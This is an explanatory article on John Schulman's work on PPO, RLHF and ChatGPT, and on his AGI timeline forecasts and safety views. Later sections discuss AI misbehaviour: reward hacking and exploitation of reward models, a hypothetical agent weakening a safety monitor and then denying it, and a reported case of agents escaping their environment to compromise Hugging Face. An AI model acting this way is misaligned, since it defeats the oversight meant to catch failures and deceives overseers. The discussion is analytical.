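# John Schulman's AGI forecasts and his moves from OpenAI to Anthropic to Thinking Machines Lab

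## Schulman's work at OpenAI, from PPO to ChatGPT

John Schulman is an AI researcher who cofounded OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, in December 2015 and stayed for almost nine years. He was first author of the paper that introduced one of the standard algorithms for training AI by trial and error, and he later led the team that turned OpenAI's language models into a chatbot. He left for Anthropic, a rival developer, in August 2024 (Fortune, 2025). By September 2026 he was chief scientist at Thinking Machines Lab, the company of OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati (Patel, 2026, *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement*).

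Since 2022, interviewers have repeatedly asked Schulman when AI will be able to do people's jobs, and he has been willing to give dates. His dates get attention largely because he built so much of the technology himself. After the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published *John Schulman (OpenAI Cofounder)*, a long interview from May 2024, a detailed commentary titled *On Dwarkesh's Podcast with OpenAI's John Schulman* appeared on the forum LessWrong. Building a technology is a different skill from predicting its course, and Schulman has been fairly open about the times when events surprised him.

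Most of the dates concern artificial general intelligence (AGI), which here means AI that can do roughly the full range of human intellectual work. Speakers define AGI differently, so a date is hard to interpret without knowing the speaker's definition. In a 2023 interview with Kara Manke for UC Berkeley, Schulman said AGI could mean AI that can "match or exceed human abilities in basically every area", which is a demanding standard. He added that the term had become vague, since GPT-4 already outdid people in many ways. A year later, the LessWrong commentator suspected that Schulman and others at OpenAI were using "a very weak definition of AGI".

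Schulman studied physics at Caltech, began a neuroscience doctorate at Berkeley, and changed departments after a stint in Pieter Abbeel's robotics lab, where he worked on getting a two-armed robot to tie knots. Each demonstration needed so much custom engineering that he doubted the methods would ever do anything sophisticated. Meanwhile, deep learning, which trains large neural networks on a lot of data, was producing much more robust systems in computer vision. He concluded that reinforcement learning was the way to bring it to robots. He joined OpenAI before finishing his doctorate because, he told Manke, he wanted to be somewhere people could talk about AGI without seeming crazy.

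### Proximal policy optimization

In reinforcement learning (RL), a program acts and receives a score. Its policy is the rule that gives each possible action a probability in each situation, and training adjusts those probabilities to favour actions that scored well.

The standard methods of the mid-2010s adjusted the policy once per batch of experience and then discarded the batch, which was wasteful. Reusing a batch for several adjustments tended to wreck the policy, because the batch records what happened when the old policy acted and becomes a worse guide as the new policy diverges from the old one. Schulman's earlier algorithm, trust region policy optimization, put a hard limit on that divergence, but it was complicated and did not work with some common network designs. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced a simpler algorithm, PPO,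 that achieved much the same effect.

PPO needs two numbers for each action in the batch. The probability ratio, *r*, is the action's probability under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one. A ratio of 1 means no change, and 1.5 means that the action has become half again as likely. The advantage, *A*, is an estimate of how much better the action turned out than the policy's usual result in that situation. Multiplying the two gives the obvious thing to maximize, since it rewards making good actions likelier. PPO maximizes this instead, averaged over the batch:

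min( r × A, clip(r, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A )

The clip function limits the ratio to a narrow band around 1, from 0.8 to 1.2 with the usual setting of ε = 0.2.

If an action has an advantage of +1 and a ratio of 1.5, the plain product is 1.5 and the clipped product is 1.2. The objective uses the smaller value, 1.2. It would still use 1.2 if training made the action twice as likely as before, so raising the action's probability further on this batch doesn't increase the objective. The policy then collects new experience, and the ratio starts again from 1. If the action still looks good, its probability can rise further.

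Taking the minimum deliberately caps the credit for a change that looks like an improvement, but not the penalty for a mistake. Suppose the action was a bad one, with an advantage of −1, and the policy has nonetheless drifted to a ratio of 1.5. The two products are now −1.5 and −1.2, and the objective counts −1.5, the full penalty. Clipping only removes the incentive to leave the band, so updates for other actions can still move a ratio outside it.

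Schulman and colleagues tested the idea on seven simulated robotics tasks, with three runs of each, on a scale where 0 was a random policy and 1 the best result. Clipping at 0.2 averaged 0.82, and the best version with a penalty for drifting instead of clipping averaged 0.74. With neither, the average was −0.39, worse than random, although only one task (a running "half cheetah") made it negative. Results on 49 Atari games were more mixed. PPO beat its closest rival, a more complicated algorithm called ACER, by 30 games to 18 on reward over the whole of training, but lost by 19 to 28 on reward at the end of it. PPO learned quickly and required changing only a few lines of code, which helps explain why it was ready to use when OpenAI needed an RL algorithm for language models.

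### Learning the reward from people

A language model is first pre-trained to predict the next piece of text across a very large body of data. The resulting model can imitate almost anything on the web, but it may well respond to a question with more questions, because some web pages list one question after another. Post-training then narrows the model's behavior to that of one character, a helpful assistant or agent.

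Schulman moved to this problem after GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model. In 2022 he told Robin Chauhan, host of the podcast TalkRL, that he had been "blown away by how smart it was" and that the next frontier was making such models useful. His argument came from RL, where an algorithm like PPO needs a reward. A programmer can write one for a simulator or a game, but nobody can write a formula for a good answer to an arbitrary question, so people have to judge what the AI did.

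Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) does this. Schulman did not invent it. He told Manke that the first recognizable version came from a paper on Atari games and simulated robots by Paul Christiano and others on OpenAI's safety team. Their follow-up work applied the method to summarizing text, and that was when Schulman decided to "jump on the bandwagon". *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the version that became the template, which turned GPT-3 into a model called InstructGPT. Schulman is one of the paper's twenty authors, but not one of the nine marked as primary. The method has three stages.

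1. **Demonstrations.** About 40 contractors wrote examples of good responses, and GPT-3 trained on roughly 13,000 prompts of this kind by plain imitation.
2. **A reward model.** The contractors ranked between four and nine responses to the same prompt, for about 33,000 prompts. A second model learned from the rankings to give any response a score.
3. **Reinforcement learning.** The model from the first stage answered some 31,000 further prompts, the reward model scored the answers, and PPO adjusted the answering model to score higher.

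The second stage rests on a simple assumption about how scores relate to choices. If *R* is the score, the chance that a person prefers response *a* to response *b* is

P(a preferred to b) = 1 / (1 + e^(R(b) − R(a)))

If two responses have equal scores, people should choose each one half the time. If *a* leads by 2 points, they should choose it about 88% of the time. Training adjusts the scores to minimize −log P for the choices people made. With a 2-point lead for *a*, the loss is about 0.13 if the contractor prefers *a* and 2.13 if the contractor prefers *b*, so confident errors are penalized heavily. Ranking nine responses produces 36 such pairs, so it was an efficient way to collect the data.

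In the third stage, the reward also includes a penalty that grows as the model's word choices move away from those of the first-stage model. The penalty limits the total change from that model, whereas PPO's clipping limits the change in each update. Both limits are there because, as Schulman explained to Chauhan, a little RL is enough for the model to start exploiting the reward model's flaws, and people then have to compare fresh samples to update the reward model. He worried less about random noise in the ratings than about consistent biases. For instance, raters often prefer longer answers, so a model trained on their choices becomes long-winded.

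The method became known because contractors preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network) to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. At equal size they preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time, or 71% when GPT-3 got a carefully written prompt with examples. In tasks where the answer should have stuck to a supplied text, the rate of made-up information fell from 41% to 21%. Measures of social bias barely moved, and scores on some standard language tests dropped until Ouyang and colleagues mixed some of the original pre-training back in. These models are long obsolete, but the result still matters because it showed that a modest amount of human judgment could be more useful to users than a hundredfold increase in size.

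Ouyang and colleagues presented this work as alignment research, which aims to make AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend. By that standard, a model that merely continues web text is misaligned, however capable it is. They cautioned that their model had learned the preferences of a particular group of contractors and researchers, who agreed with one another only about 73% of the time.

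### WebGPT and the two branches

Schulman came to ChatGPT through a different project, WebGPT, which in 2021 connected a language model to a text-only web browser. The model could search, scroll, click on links and save quotations, then write an answer with citations. OpenAI had tried something similar in its early days with World of Bits, whose agents worked from the raw pixels on the screen, but gave up because, Schulman told Chauhan, it was "way too early". The WebGPT team started with trivia questions, which went easily, and moved on to open-ended questions from Reddit's "Explain Like I'm Five".

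The project tested whether a model that had learned from essays and conversations could carry out a process with many steps, and it could. It also aimed to improve truthfulness. Raters had to judge detailed answers on topics in science or history that they knew nothing about, and citations gave them sources to check.

People usually want to ask follow-up questions, so the team decided that the next version should hold a conversation. They built it on GPT-3.5, which finished training in early 2022, and soon noticed how good it was at helping with code. Browsing, the project's original purpose, came to matter less because the model could already answer so much without it.

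That left OpenAI with two lines of work, Schulman told Patel. The main one was the instruction-following models that succeeded InstructGPT, since customers were already using them, and the chat assistant was secondary. When GPT-4 finished training in August 2022, the first tuned versions were instruction-following models, which were sometimes amazing and sometimes unhinged. People forgot about chat for a while. Then the team combined the data from both projects to get the best of each.

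Schulman thinks chat won out because it was a clearer task. "Complete this text in a helpful way" is a vague instruction for both the model and the person writing its training examples. Most people have some idea of how a helpful robot should talk, so the chat examples were more consistent, and so was the model's personality.

It was also surprisingly easy to teach the model what it couldn't do. Early versions would write that they had sent an email or called an Uber. The team added a small set of examples in which the assistant explained that it lacked the ability, and the model began to write that it lacked other abilities the examples had never mentioned. Schulman recalled using "something like 30 examples", though no published experiment supports the figure. He said the experience changed his mind about hallucination, which he had come to see as something straightforward methods could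 reduce.

The public response to ChatGPT surprised Schulman a good deal. Some 30 or 40 friends and relatives had tried the chatbot before its release, and he told Manke that they liked it but "no one really raved about it". Inside OpenAI, people were more excited about GPT-4.

### How his expectations moved

He had guessed low before. In 2024 he told Patel that AI had progressed faster than he expected in 2019, the year of GPT-2. He already believed in scaling, the idea that bigger models with more data keep improving, but GPT-2 had not convinced him that language models would change everything. He redirected his own work and his team's only after GPT-3. Two low guesses are too few to show whether his later dates are too early or too late.

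According to TeamDay's *John Schulman*, a web summary of a 2025 interview, he thought that a few people with full hindsight could have built a model as good as GPT-3.5 in 2018 or 2019. He pointed to nanoGPT, a small language-model program that one person wrote. TeamDay prints the remark in two different wordings, so only the gist is usable. TeamDay's writer takes this to mean that the obstacle was a lack of knowledge and conviction, not of computing power. But the hypothetical team would start with methods that OpenAI reached after several failures, including World of Bits and Universe, a collection of games and web tasks that Schulman now considers a correct idea about a decade ahead of its time.

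His interest in safety is older than any of the language-model work. In 2016 he was the only OpenAI author on Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, whose lead author, Dario Amodei, was then at Google and later cofounded Anthropic. The paper is about accidents, meaning harm that nobody intended and that follows from a badly chosen objective or a careless training process. It lists five problems and illustrates them with an office-cleaning robot:

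- It might knock over a vase because that is the quickest route (side effects).
- It might switch off its own vision so that it sees no mess (reward hacking).
- It might have to decide what counts as rubbish when it can seldom ask (scalable oversight).
- It might try out a wet mop on an electrical socket (safe exploration).
- It might carry office habits onto a factory floor (distributional shift).

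Co-authorship is modest evidence of what any one author cared about, but Schulman's later work supports the inference. RLHF tackles a version of the third problem, and his worries about exploiting a reward model are the second. The paper's approach also resembles his. Amodei and colleagues focused on faults that researchers could study immediately and set aside superintelligent agents. Seven years later, Schulman told Manke that misuse was already a concern but that an AI takeover was "quite unlikely", because current models only tried to produce one message that a reader would approve of.

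By the spring of 2024, Schulman was running post-training at OpenAI, a job that ranged from RL algorithms to hiring raters. GPT-4's rating in head-to-head comparisons had risen by about 100 points since its release, and he told Patel that most of the gain came from post-training. He expected post-training to take up a growing share of computing power. His team was also about to publish the Model Spec, a document on how OpenAI's models should behave when the wishes of users, developers, the company and everyone else conflict. He said the existing methods might not be enough for higher-stakes uses than chat.

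## What Schulman has said about when AGI will arrive

Between 2022 and 2026, Schulman gave interviewers at least eight estimates of when AI would reach some milestone. The milestones range from finishing a coding project to outdoing the best human experts, so two answers of "five years" can mean quite different things. Adding each answer to the date of the interview gives these calendar dates:

| Interview | Milestone | Schulman's answer | Calendar date | Status in December 2026 |
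|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | AI does most present jobs better than people | "five years or so" | About 2027 | Not yet due, looks too early |
| 2022 | Gradual shift of work to AI | 10 or 15 years | 2032–2037 | Not yet due |
| May 2024 | AI carries out whole coding projects | One or two years | May 2025–May 2026 | Largely right |
| May 2024 | AGI | Not next year, "could be two or three years" | May 2026–May 2027 | Right about the next year; the rest is only a possibility |
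| May 2024 | AI replaces Schulman's own job | "Maybe five years" | About May 2029 | Not yet due |
| September 2026 | Usable but uneven AI remote worker | About a year | About September 2027 | Not yet due |
| September 2026 | AI researchers become ten times as productive | Two years | About September 2028 | Not yet due |
| September 2026 | AI beats top experts at all cognitive work done on a computer | Three to four years | September 2029–September 2030 | Not yet due |

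### The 2022 answer about "most jobs"

In 2022, a listener asked Schulman for his median estimate of when AGI would arrive, meaning the date it is as likely to arrive before as after. Schulman didn't give one. He told Chauhan that AGI was "not too far away", with a lot of false starts on the way, and then gave a forecast for a different milestone. He expected that in "five years or so" AI would do a better job than humans at most of the jobs humans do now. He added that he didn't mean all jobs, that people would want to keep humans in control of some work, and that the process would be gradual, over 10 or 15 years.

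The episode opens with a clip of the five-year sentence without those qualifications, so anyone who heard only the opening could take it as a forecast of mass replacement by 2027. The full answer is a forecast of what AI will be able to do, with a much slower change in who does the work.

"Most jobs" is a demanding milestone because many jobs, such as cooking, nursing, building and driving, require physical work. A model that excelled at all computer work would still not do those jobs better than people do. Schulman didn't say whether he was counting on robots to do them.

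A few minutes earlier, Chauhan had asked whether people would one day recognize a particular model as the first AGI. Schulman thought people would repeatedly call a model AGI and then find that it didn't do everything they wanted. He expected a long series of models that were superhuman at most things but still had weaknesses. He gave no date for this prediction, but it has been accurate so far.

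Schulman gave no date in the 2023 Berkeley interview either. When Manke asked about the next frontier, Schulman described "a gradual process of automating more things", with people moving to the parts of a task where they could contribute most.

### Three claims from May 2024

Schulman made one claim each about coding, AGI and his own job at different points in his interview with Patel. He was more committed to some of these claims than to others.

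When Patel asked what the next five years would bring, Schulman said that within one or two years models would do much more involved tasks, such as a whole coding project instead of a suggestion for one function. A model might take high-level instructions, write whatever files it needed, test the code, look at the output and perhaps try again. He introduced this example with "you could imagine", but he stated the general point about longer tasks without much hedging.

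Schulman made the AGI remark while discussing a hypothetical. Patel described a model that worked like a human colleague and asked what was wrong with expecting one by the following year. Schulman doubted that better coherence over long tasks would be enough to reach AGI, but admitted that he couldn't say what the main remaining weaknesses would be. In that case, Patel said, OpenAI should be planning for AGI very soon. Schulman agreed that this was reasonable, and Patel asked what the plan would be if AGI arrived within about a year. During that discussion, Schulman said he didn't think it would happen next year but that the conversation was still useful: "It could be two or three years instead."

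Patel hadn't asked for a median at that point, and Schulman gave no probability. Someone who thought AGI had a 15% chance of arriving within three years could have said the same thing. The remark therefore isn't a prediction that AGI would arrive in 2027, but it is still somewhat significant because OpenAI's head of post-training was treating AGI within three years as a possibility to plan for.

The episode's title, however, includes the phrase "plan for 2027 AGI", which uses the later end of "two or three years" and drops the "could". The chapter containing the remark is headed "Plan for AGI 2025", which is the year in Patel's hypothetical and the one date Schulman had rejected. A newsletter shortened the interview further, to "AGI 2027; ASI 2029", where ASI means artificial superintelligence, though Schulman gave no date for superintelligence. The 2029 presumably comes from his answer about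 his own job, but an AI could replace one researcher without being better than every expert in every field.

That answer came at the end of the interview, when Patel asked Schulman for his median timeline for AI replacing him. "Maybe five years," Schulman said. This is the closest of the three claims to a proper forecast, since Patel asked for a median and the milestone is fairly concrete. But Schulman answered quickly and didn't define replacement. Earlier in the interview, he had suggested that people might still oversee important decisions even if AI could run a successful business alone. So AI might be able to do his job in 2029 but not have replaced him.

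### Why he expected progress, and what could delay it

Schulman was optimistic mainly because training on long tasks had barely begun. Most training in 2024 taught models to do one step at a time, and he saw "a lot of low-hanging fruit" in training them on whole projects, whether by rewarding the final output or each step.

He also expected stronger models to need less teaching. With enough data, developers can get a weak model to do almost anything, but they have to work on each skill separately. A stronger model might see a couple of examples of recovering from a mistake and apply them to situations its training didn't cover. This matters for long tasks because something nearly always goes wrong, and the models of 2024 tended to get stuck then.

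Schulman thought there could even be a sudden jump in the length of tasks models can handle. He reasoned that people probably use much the same mental processes to plan for next month as for a hundred years from now, since they can describe either goal in words and then work towards it. If models are similar, one that learns to handle moderately long tasks might soon handle far longer ones. Patel asked whether each increase in task length, from an hour to a week to a month, would instead take ten times as much computing power. Schulman doubted that the relationship would be so simple.

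The reasons for a later date were less clear. Human experts have taste and deal well with ambiguity, and he thought both might matter for research. Models also had trouble thinking hard about a problem or paying attention to what the user had asked. More mundane obstacles included using software interfaces and acting in the physical world, but he expected these to be fairly short-lived.

Models also had trouble learning on the job. They could learn from one enormous training run, or temporarily from the text in their context, but there was little in between. Schulman expected more research on long tasks to make the need for a middle option clear.

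Schulman couldn't derive a date for AGI from these arguments. He could explain why the next improvement looked easy, but he couldn't estimate how long the remaining deficits would last, because he had just said he couldn't name the main ones. His estimate of three or five years was a judgment by someone with an unusually good view of the research, and it's hard to see how anyone could check it except by waiting.

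By December 2025, Schulman was using tools of the sort he had forecast. According to daily.dev's summary of his interview with Cursor, a maker of AI coding software, he regularly uses Cursor and the coding agent Claude Code, and he uses GPT-5 Pro to search the literature and develop ideas. The summary gives no date for AGI.

In September 2026 Patel brought Schulman together with Beren Millidge, chief technology officer of the open-source AI developer Zyphra, and Charlie O'Neill, head of model training at Baseten. Patel asked them what the most likely technical reason would be if superintelligence had not transformed the world by 2036. Schulman said that when a new model comes out, people declare that it's AGI, and then it "starts to feel dumb after a month or so". He had told Chauhan something similar four years earlier.

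He also said the cycle might continue because each model catches up with people in some areas, but the work still slows down wherever the model's judgment is poor or it can't check itself well enough. So a model that writes far more code than a person doesn't make a researcher a hundred times more productive. He found it hard to predict how many more cycles there would be.

### The September 2026 timelines

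The discussion ended with a round of quick predictions. *我们距离RSI还有多远？* ("How far are we from RSI?"), an article by 张 on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, reports all three guests' answers. RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI does the research that produces better AI.

| Milestone | Schulman | Millidge | O'Neill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote worker that can carry out a complex month-long project with colleagues | About a year, good at some things and less good at others | Three years | About a year with good software interfaces, two if it has to use a browser |
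| AI researchers ten times as productive | Two years | Two years | Five to ten years |
| AI better than top human experts at all cognitive work | Three to four years | About five years, later in neglected areas | Five to ten years |

In 张's opening, all three guests accept tenfold productivity within two years, but further down O'Neill's estimate is five to ten years. The later passage is probably right because it includes O'Neill's reason. O'Neill thought the bottleneck was a researcher's ability to absorb results and decide which experiment to run next, which faster coding does little to improve.

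Schulman and O'Neill disagree most about how hard it is for AI to do AI research. Schulman considers it relatively easy because so much of the work is code and mathematics. O'Neill thinks automating AI research is roughly equivalent to reaching superintelligence, and separates research that optimizes a known target from open-ended science, where nobody can specify the target beforehand. O'Neill's example was the origin of GPT. DeepMind had been pursuing intelligence through games, but improving game scores would not have led anyone to pre-training on text, which Alec Radford chose instead.

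Schulman accepts some of this. He told the others that deciding what people actually want would be the last part of the work left to humans, even if AI did everything technical. Post-training teams are large, he said, because someone has to judge how a model should behave in countless situations. This is slightly at odds with his forecast, because if choosing the right goal is a skill, an AI that beats top experts at all computer-based work will have it too. The two views are consistent if people keep that role because the decision is rightfully theirs, whether or not they are better at it.

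Researchers had also not solved learning on the job, more than two years after Schulman pointed to this gap. According to O'Neill, when developers keep updating a model in small batches for one company or task, the model starts to lose general abilities after some hundreds of updates by imitation. Reinforcement learning changes the model less, so it preserves more of those abilities but adds little new knowledge.

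Schulman's account of the field is a good reason to treat all these dates as uncertain. He recalled that in OpenAI's early days, people suspected that predicting the next word would never produce intelligence, because the interesting parts of a text contribute so little to the score that noise would drown them out. Next-word prediction worked despite that concern. He thinks the most important advances have often come when training on one thing improved another and nobody had good reason to expect it. Forecasters can't predict when such surprises will happen or assume there will be more.

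Outside opinion was divided that autumn. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) expected AI to match the best human experts in every field by 2030, close to Schulman's own estimate. Earlier in the year, Patel would have said "at least the better part of a decade". The agreement is weak support for Schulman's forecast because Patel had been debating the question on the podcast in the months between.

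Lambert (2026), in *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence*, suggested that top researchers expect AI to surpass them within a few years because they see how quickly it is improving at engineering. Lambert agreed that models would soon be superhuman at running code across large numbers of chips, but thought this would make experiments easier without making the models very different in kind. Lambert's argument applies fairly directly to Schulman, who argued that AI research is largely code and mathematics.

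### Whether he changed his mind

Schulman's main estimates were five years in 2022, five in 2024 and three to four in 2026. The milestones he was predicting also changed, so the later dates don't necessarily mean that he pushed his forecast back.

A rough comparison of Schulman's 2024 and 2026 forecasts gives no good evidence that he revised his view. In 2024 he expected AI to replace him in his job by about May 2029. His 2026 forecast implies that AI will beat top experts at all computer-based cognitive work by some time between September 2029 and September 2030. That work includes the job of a chief scientist at an AI company, so at face value his estimate moved back by 4 to 16 months. But the 2026 milestone is much harder, and Schulman thinks AI research will be one of the easier parts of it, so he may well expect AI to be able to do his own job before that milestone is reached.

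The five years in the 2022 forecast would end in about 2027, but in September 2026 Schulman expected the AI remote worker of 2027 to be good at only some things. Such a system would not do most human jobs better than people, especially as many of those jobs don't happen at a computer. His later answer implies that the earlier one was too optimistic. It also suggests that he no longer expected AGI by May 2027, the later end of "two or three years", at least on a broad definition of AGI.

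### Scoring the coding forecast

Of Schulman's forecasts that something would happen by a given date, only the one about coding projects has come due. The best-known measure of progress on long tasks is the "time horizon" from METR, an organization that evaluates AI models. It is the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR put the horizon at about an hour in March 2025 and at up to 27 hours for the public models of November 2026, with a doubling time of about 3.6 months. The later figure comes from newer, harder tasks, so the two aren't strictly comparable.

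Schulman's window ran from May 2025 to May 2026. Working back from 27 hours at METR's rate gives a horizon of roughly eight or nine hours in May 2026. A skilled programmer can finish a small project in that time, including the writing, testing and correcting that Schulman described. In May 2025 the horizon was probably closer to an hour and a half, so "two years" was a better guess than "one".

Projects much larger than Schulman's example followed almost immediately. Jarred Sumner's *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (July 2026) describes how one engineer supervising Anthropic's model Claude moved about 535,000 lines of code from one programming language to another in 11 days. The job was unusually well specified, because the existing program already showed what the new one had to do. It is therefore little evidence of how well a model handles ambiguity, one of the deficits Schulman had expected to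 remain.

Results from inside AI companies show weaker performance. In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026), OpenAI estimated that in October its agents completed, without help, 46% of the research tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, used this kind of data to argue that METR's benchmark greatly overstates what AI can do in ordinary work. At an 80% success rate, the horizons that Naam extrapolated from METR's results were 33 times as long as the one OpenAI observed internally and 41 times as long as Google's.

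Naam's objection is stronger against the forecasts that are still open. In 2024 Schulman said that models would be able to carry out coding projects, and by May 2026 they could, at least when the goal was clear and the result was easy to test. He didn't say they would do it reliably on any task a company gave them. Replacing a researcher or making researchers ten times as productive would require something much closer to that level of reliability.

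## What Schulman said should happen if AGI came early

Schulman didn't have a plan ready when Patel asked, in May 2024, what OpenAI would do if a model as good as a human colleague arrived within about a year. He worked out his answer as Patel pushed on it. Put in order, his argument in the interview with Patel goes like this:

1. Researchers' understanding of their own models is "still rudimentary in a lot of ways".
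2. If AGI came much sooner than expected, a developer should therefore slow training and deployment until it is fairly sure that it can handle the system safely.
3. If one developer slowed down alone, its rivals would keep racing, and staying ahead of them might require compromising on safety.
4. The leading developers would therefore need to agree on limits.
5. Few organizations can train the largest models, so an agreement seems possible.

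To slow down, a developer could hold off on training the next, smarter model, or train it only in a sandbox, an environment cut off from outside systems. It could also release the current model to fewer people. If the developers were coordinating, they could also rule out kinds of training that looked especially risky.

### What the pause would wait for

Patel asked what the companies would be waiting for once they had all paused. "I don't have a good answer to that," Schulman said, though he thought getting everyone to coordinate would already be a pretty good outcome. When Patel pressed him, he said the companies could deploy once they had solved the technical problems of alignment "well enough", so that very capable AIs would carry out people's wishes and nobody could use them to cause a catastrophe.

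That gives the pause an end point, but Schulman didn't propose a test that would let companies check whether the others had reached it. Each company would have a commercial reason to decide early that its own alignment work was good enough.

He also wasn't sure how the companies could keep such an agreement going for long. His optimism rested on cost and complexity, since people weren't going to "recreate this stuff at home". This is a decent reason to think that a few companies could reach an agreement, but it is weakest in the early-AGI scenario, where he most wanted one. Patel had supposed that AGI came early because it was much easier than anyone expected. If it were easier, it would probably be cheaper too, and more organizations could build it.

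### Small releases and several layers of protection

Patel then asked what would count as evidence that a system wasn't going to attempt a coup or help a person carry one out. Schulman hoped that developers would never have to settle that question all at once. He preferred that they keep releasing models that are each a little better than the last, checking each time that safety and alignment have improved in step with capability. If the results started to look scary, they could slow down. He worried that a long lockdown would cause a "big buildup in potential energy", with much stronger systems left unreleased.

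Small steps are attractive because experience with one model says a lot about the next if the two are similar. But Schulman had told Patel a few minutes earlier that the ability to handle long tasks might improve suddenly, and after a sudden jump the previous model would be a poor guide. He accepted that this would make it hard to know whether a system was safe to release, and said he couldn't give a generic answer. He did list what he would want:

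- **Evaluations during training.** These would look for misbehavior and for sudden jumps in capability.
- **Tests harsher than real use.** Developers would simulate deployment and try to make the model misbehave, in conditions much more likely to cause a failure than the real ones.
- **Monitoring after release.** Something would watch what the deployed AIs were doing and detect trouble immediately.
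- **A trustworthy model underneath.** The model itself should behave well and strongly resist serious misuse, so that safety doesn't depend on the monitoring alone.

Schulman called this combination "defense in depth", and its value depends on whether the layers fail independently. Suppose each of three layers misses one dangerous action in ten. If the misses are unrelated, only one in a thousand gets past all three. But if a misbehaving model is also good at fooling its tests and its monitor, the layers fail together, and close to one in ten could get through.

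### Whether a model would have a reason to seek power

Schulman was fairly relaxed about the training methods of the time. He told Patel that RLHF, which rewards a model for answers people approve of, "does feel very safe" because the model's only goal is to produce text that wins approval.

He knew the standard argument against this, called instrumental convergence. Money, computing power and freedom from interference are useful for almost any goal, so a capable AI might pursue them whatever its goal. Schulman found this hard to believe for well-specified tasks. If someone asks a model to write a small web app, it's not obvious why the model would first try to take over the world.

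He made an exception for open-ended goals such as "make money," which might well lead to "nefarious behavior." Long tasks that involve tools also worried him a little, because a model might take "wacky" intermediate steps that made no sense to a person, even if it aimed only for a good result. He didn't think anyone needed to be scared yet, since the models of 2024 could hardly do anything coherent over a long period.

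By 2026 AI models could carry out long tasks, so Schulman's exception for such tasks matters more than it did. For example, a company might tell an agent to speed up software that is slowed partly by a safety monitor. The agent might take the instruction as permission to weaken the monitor, and then deny having done so.

An agent could do this without wanting power, and the example fits Schulman's warning about strange intermediate steps quite well. It fits less well with the comfort he took from ordinary tasks, because the instruction is routine, unlike "make money". The false denial also counts against the idea that seeking approval is safe, because a model can win approval by giving a false account of what it did. The agent would also have weakened the monitoring that is supposed to catch whatever the other layers miss.

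That example is hypothetical, but Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) describes a real incident in which OpenAI's agents escaped their intended environment and compromised Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI then paused parts of its work on frontier models. This doesn't make Schulman's list a bad one, but an agent that can get around one layer may be able to get around others, so developers shouldn't multiply the failure rates as if the layers were independent.

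### Keeping people in charge of companies

Later in the interview, Patel asked what would happen when AI could run entire firms. Schulman said that society might not want to let it do so immediately, and that people could keep making the important decisions even if a model could make them successfully. He said that AI has no intrinsic desires unless developers put them in, so people could still decide what it was for.

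Patel doubted that this would survive competition, and compared it to Amdahl's law, a rule from computing about how the slowest part of a process limits the whole. If human decisions take up 10% of a project's time and AI does the other 90% ten times as fast, the project takes 19% of its original time, so it is about five times as fast. Even if the AI's share took no time, the firm could be at most ten times as fast as before. A rival firm that removed its humans would not have this limit, and neither would a country that allowed firms to do so.

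Schulman replied that if firms with people were losing to firms without any, "you would obviously need some kind of regulation" against running a company with no humans in the loop. Patel thought this would be very hard to enforce, because governments would have to define which processes were important and monitor every firm, and China might not join in. He suggested that it might be better to make the models trustworthy before release, so that no human in the loop was needed.

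Schulman agreed that it would be "non-trivial". He thought either every country would have to accept the rule, or the companies that provide the models would have to impose it on their customers. The second is much easier to enforce because there are so few providers, which is also why he thought a pause was possible. But it wouldn't cover models that anyone can download and run without the developer.

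He also questioned whether firms without people would outcompete firms that kept them. He thought they might do better most of the time but occasionally fail badly in unusual situations, and that liability for the damage would give owners a reason to care about those failures. This is probably his best reply to Patel, because it gives firms a selfish reason to keep people. But it only works if the owners can pay for the damage, and the worst failures could cost more than a company is worth.

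Schulman thought human control might not need to be permanent. If researchers had completely solved alignment, and AIs were benevolent and more accountable than people, he said, then "maybe it's okay having the AIs run the firms". He thought that was far off, and expected a period in which AIs looked better in the short term but still had serious problems.

### Mowshowitz's review

Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who follows AI closely, wrote the LessWrong commentary on the interview. By the time the commentary appeared, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike had left OpenAI, and Schulman had become head of alignment there. Leike had warned against expecting the techniques Schulman used on current models to work on far more capable ones. Mowshowitz therefore read the interview as a look at how Schulman thought about alignment before he knew he would be in charge of it.

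Mowshowitz was "pleasantly surprised and impressed", mostly by Schulman's willingness to say that he didn't know. In Mowshowitz's view, Schulman had no good plan for alignment but was less confused about that than most people in similar jobs. Mowshowitz had never heard a good plan for AGI arriving suddenly at several companies, and he thought Schulman's guesses were roughly in the right direction.

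The main criticism was that Schulman's reactions were far too mild for what he was describing. He expected AI to do his job in about five years, yet he talked as if the world would otherwise stay fairly normal. Mowshowitz thought Schulman was planning to scale up a set of messy solutions that work on today's models, and that these would tend to fail together once a system could outwit its developers. He credited Schulman for admitting the "make money" case of instrumental convergence but called his understanding of the concept basic.

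Some commenters were harsher. One counted the maybes in Schulman's answer about being careful ("maybe" not training a smarter model, "maybe" not deploying at scale) and concluded that OpenAI had no real plan and that its talk of safety was lip service. Another argued that ChatGPT already showed a gap between what developers reward and what they want, and that Schulman's picture of what motivates a model was too simple. A third asked what deeper understanding of instrumental convergence Schulman was supposedly missing.

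That last question is fair, because Schulman had stated the argument correctly and given a reason to doubt it for narrow tasks. The complaint about the maybes has more merit. Patel's scenario was a surprise, and improvised answers are bound to be vague, but Schulman himself said it was reasonable for OpenAI to plan for AGI very soon. As head of post-training, he would presumably have known of any detailed plan.

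### What Schulman said about slowing down in 2026

In July 2026, Schulman signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement from 1,386 employees of leading AI companies. The signatories warned that once AI automates AI research, capabilities could grow faster than anyone's ability to understand or control them. They said competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone, and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing progress.

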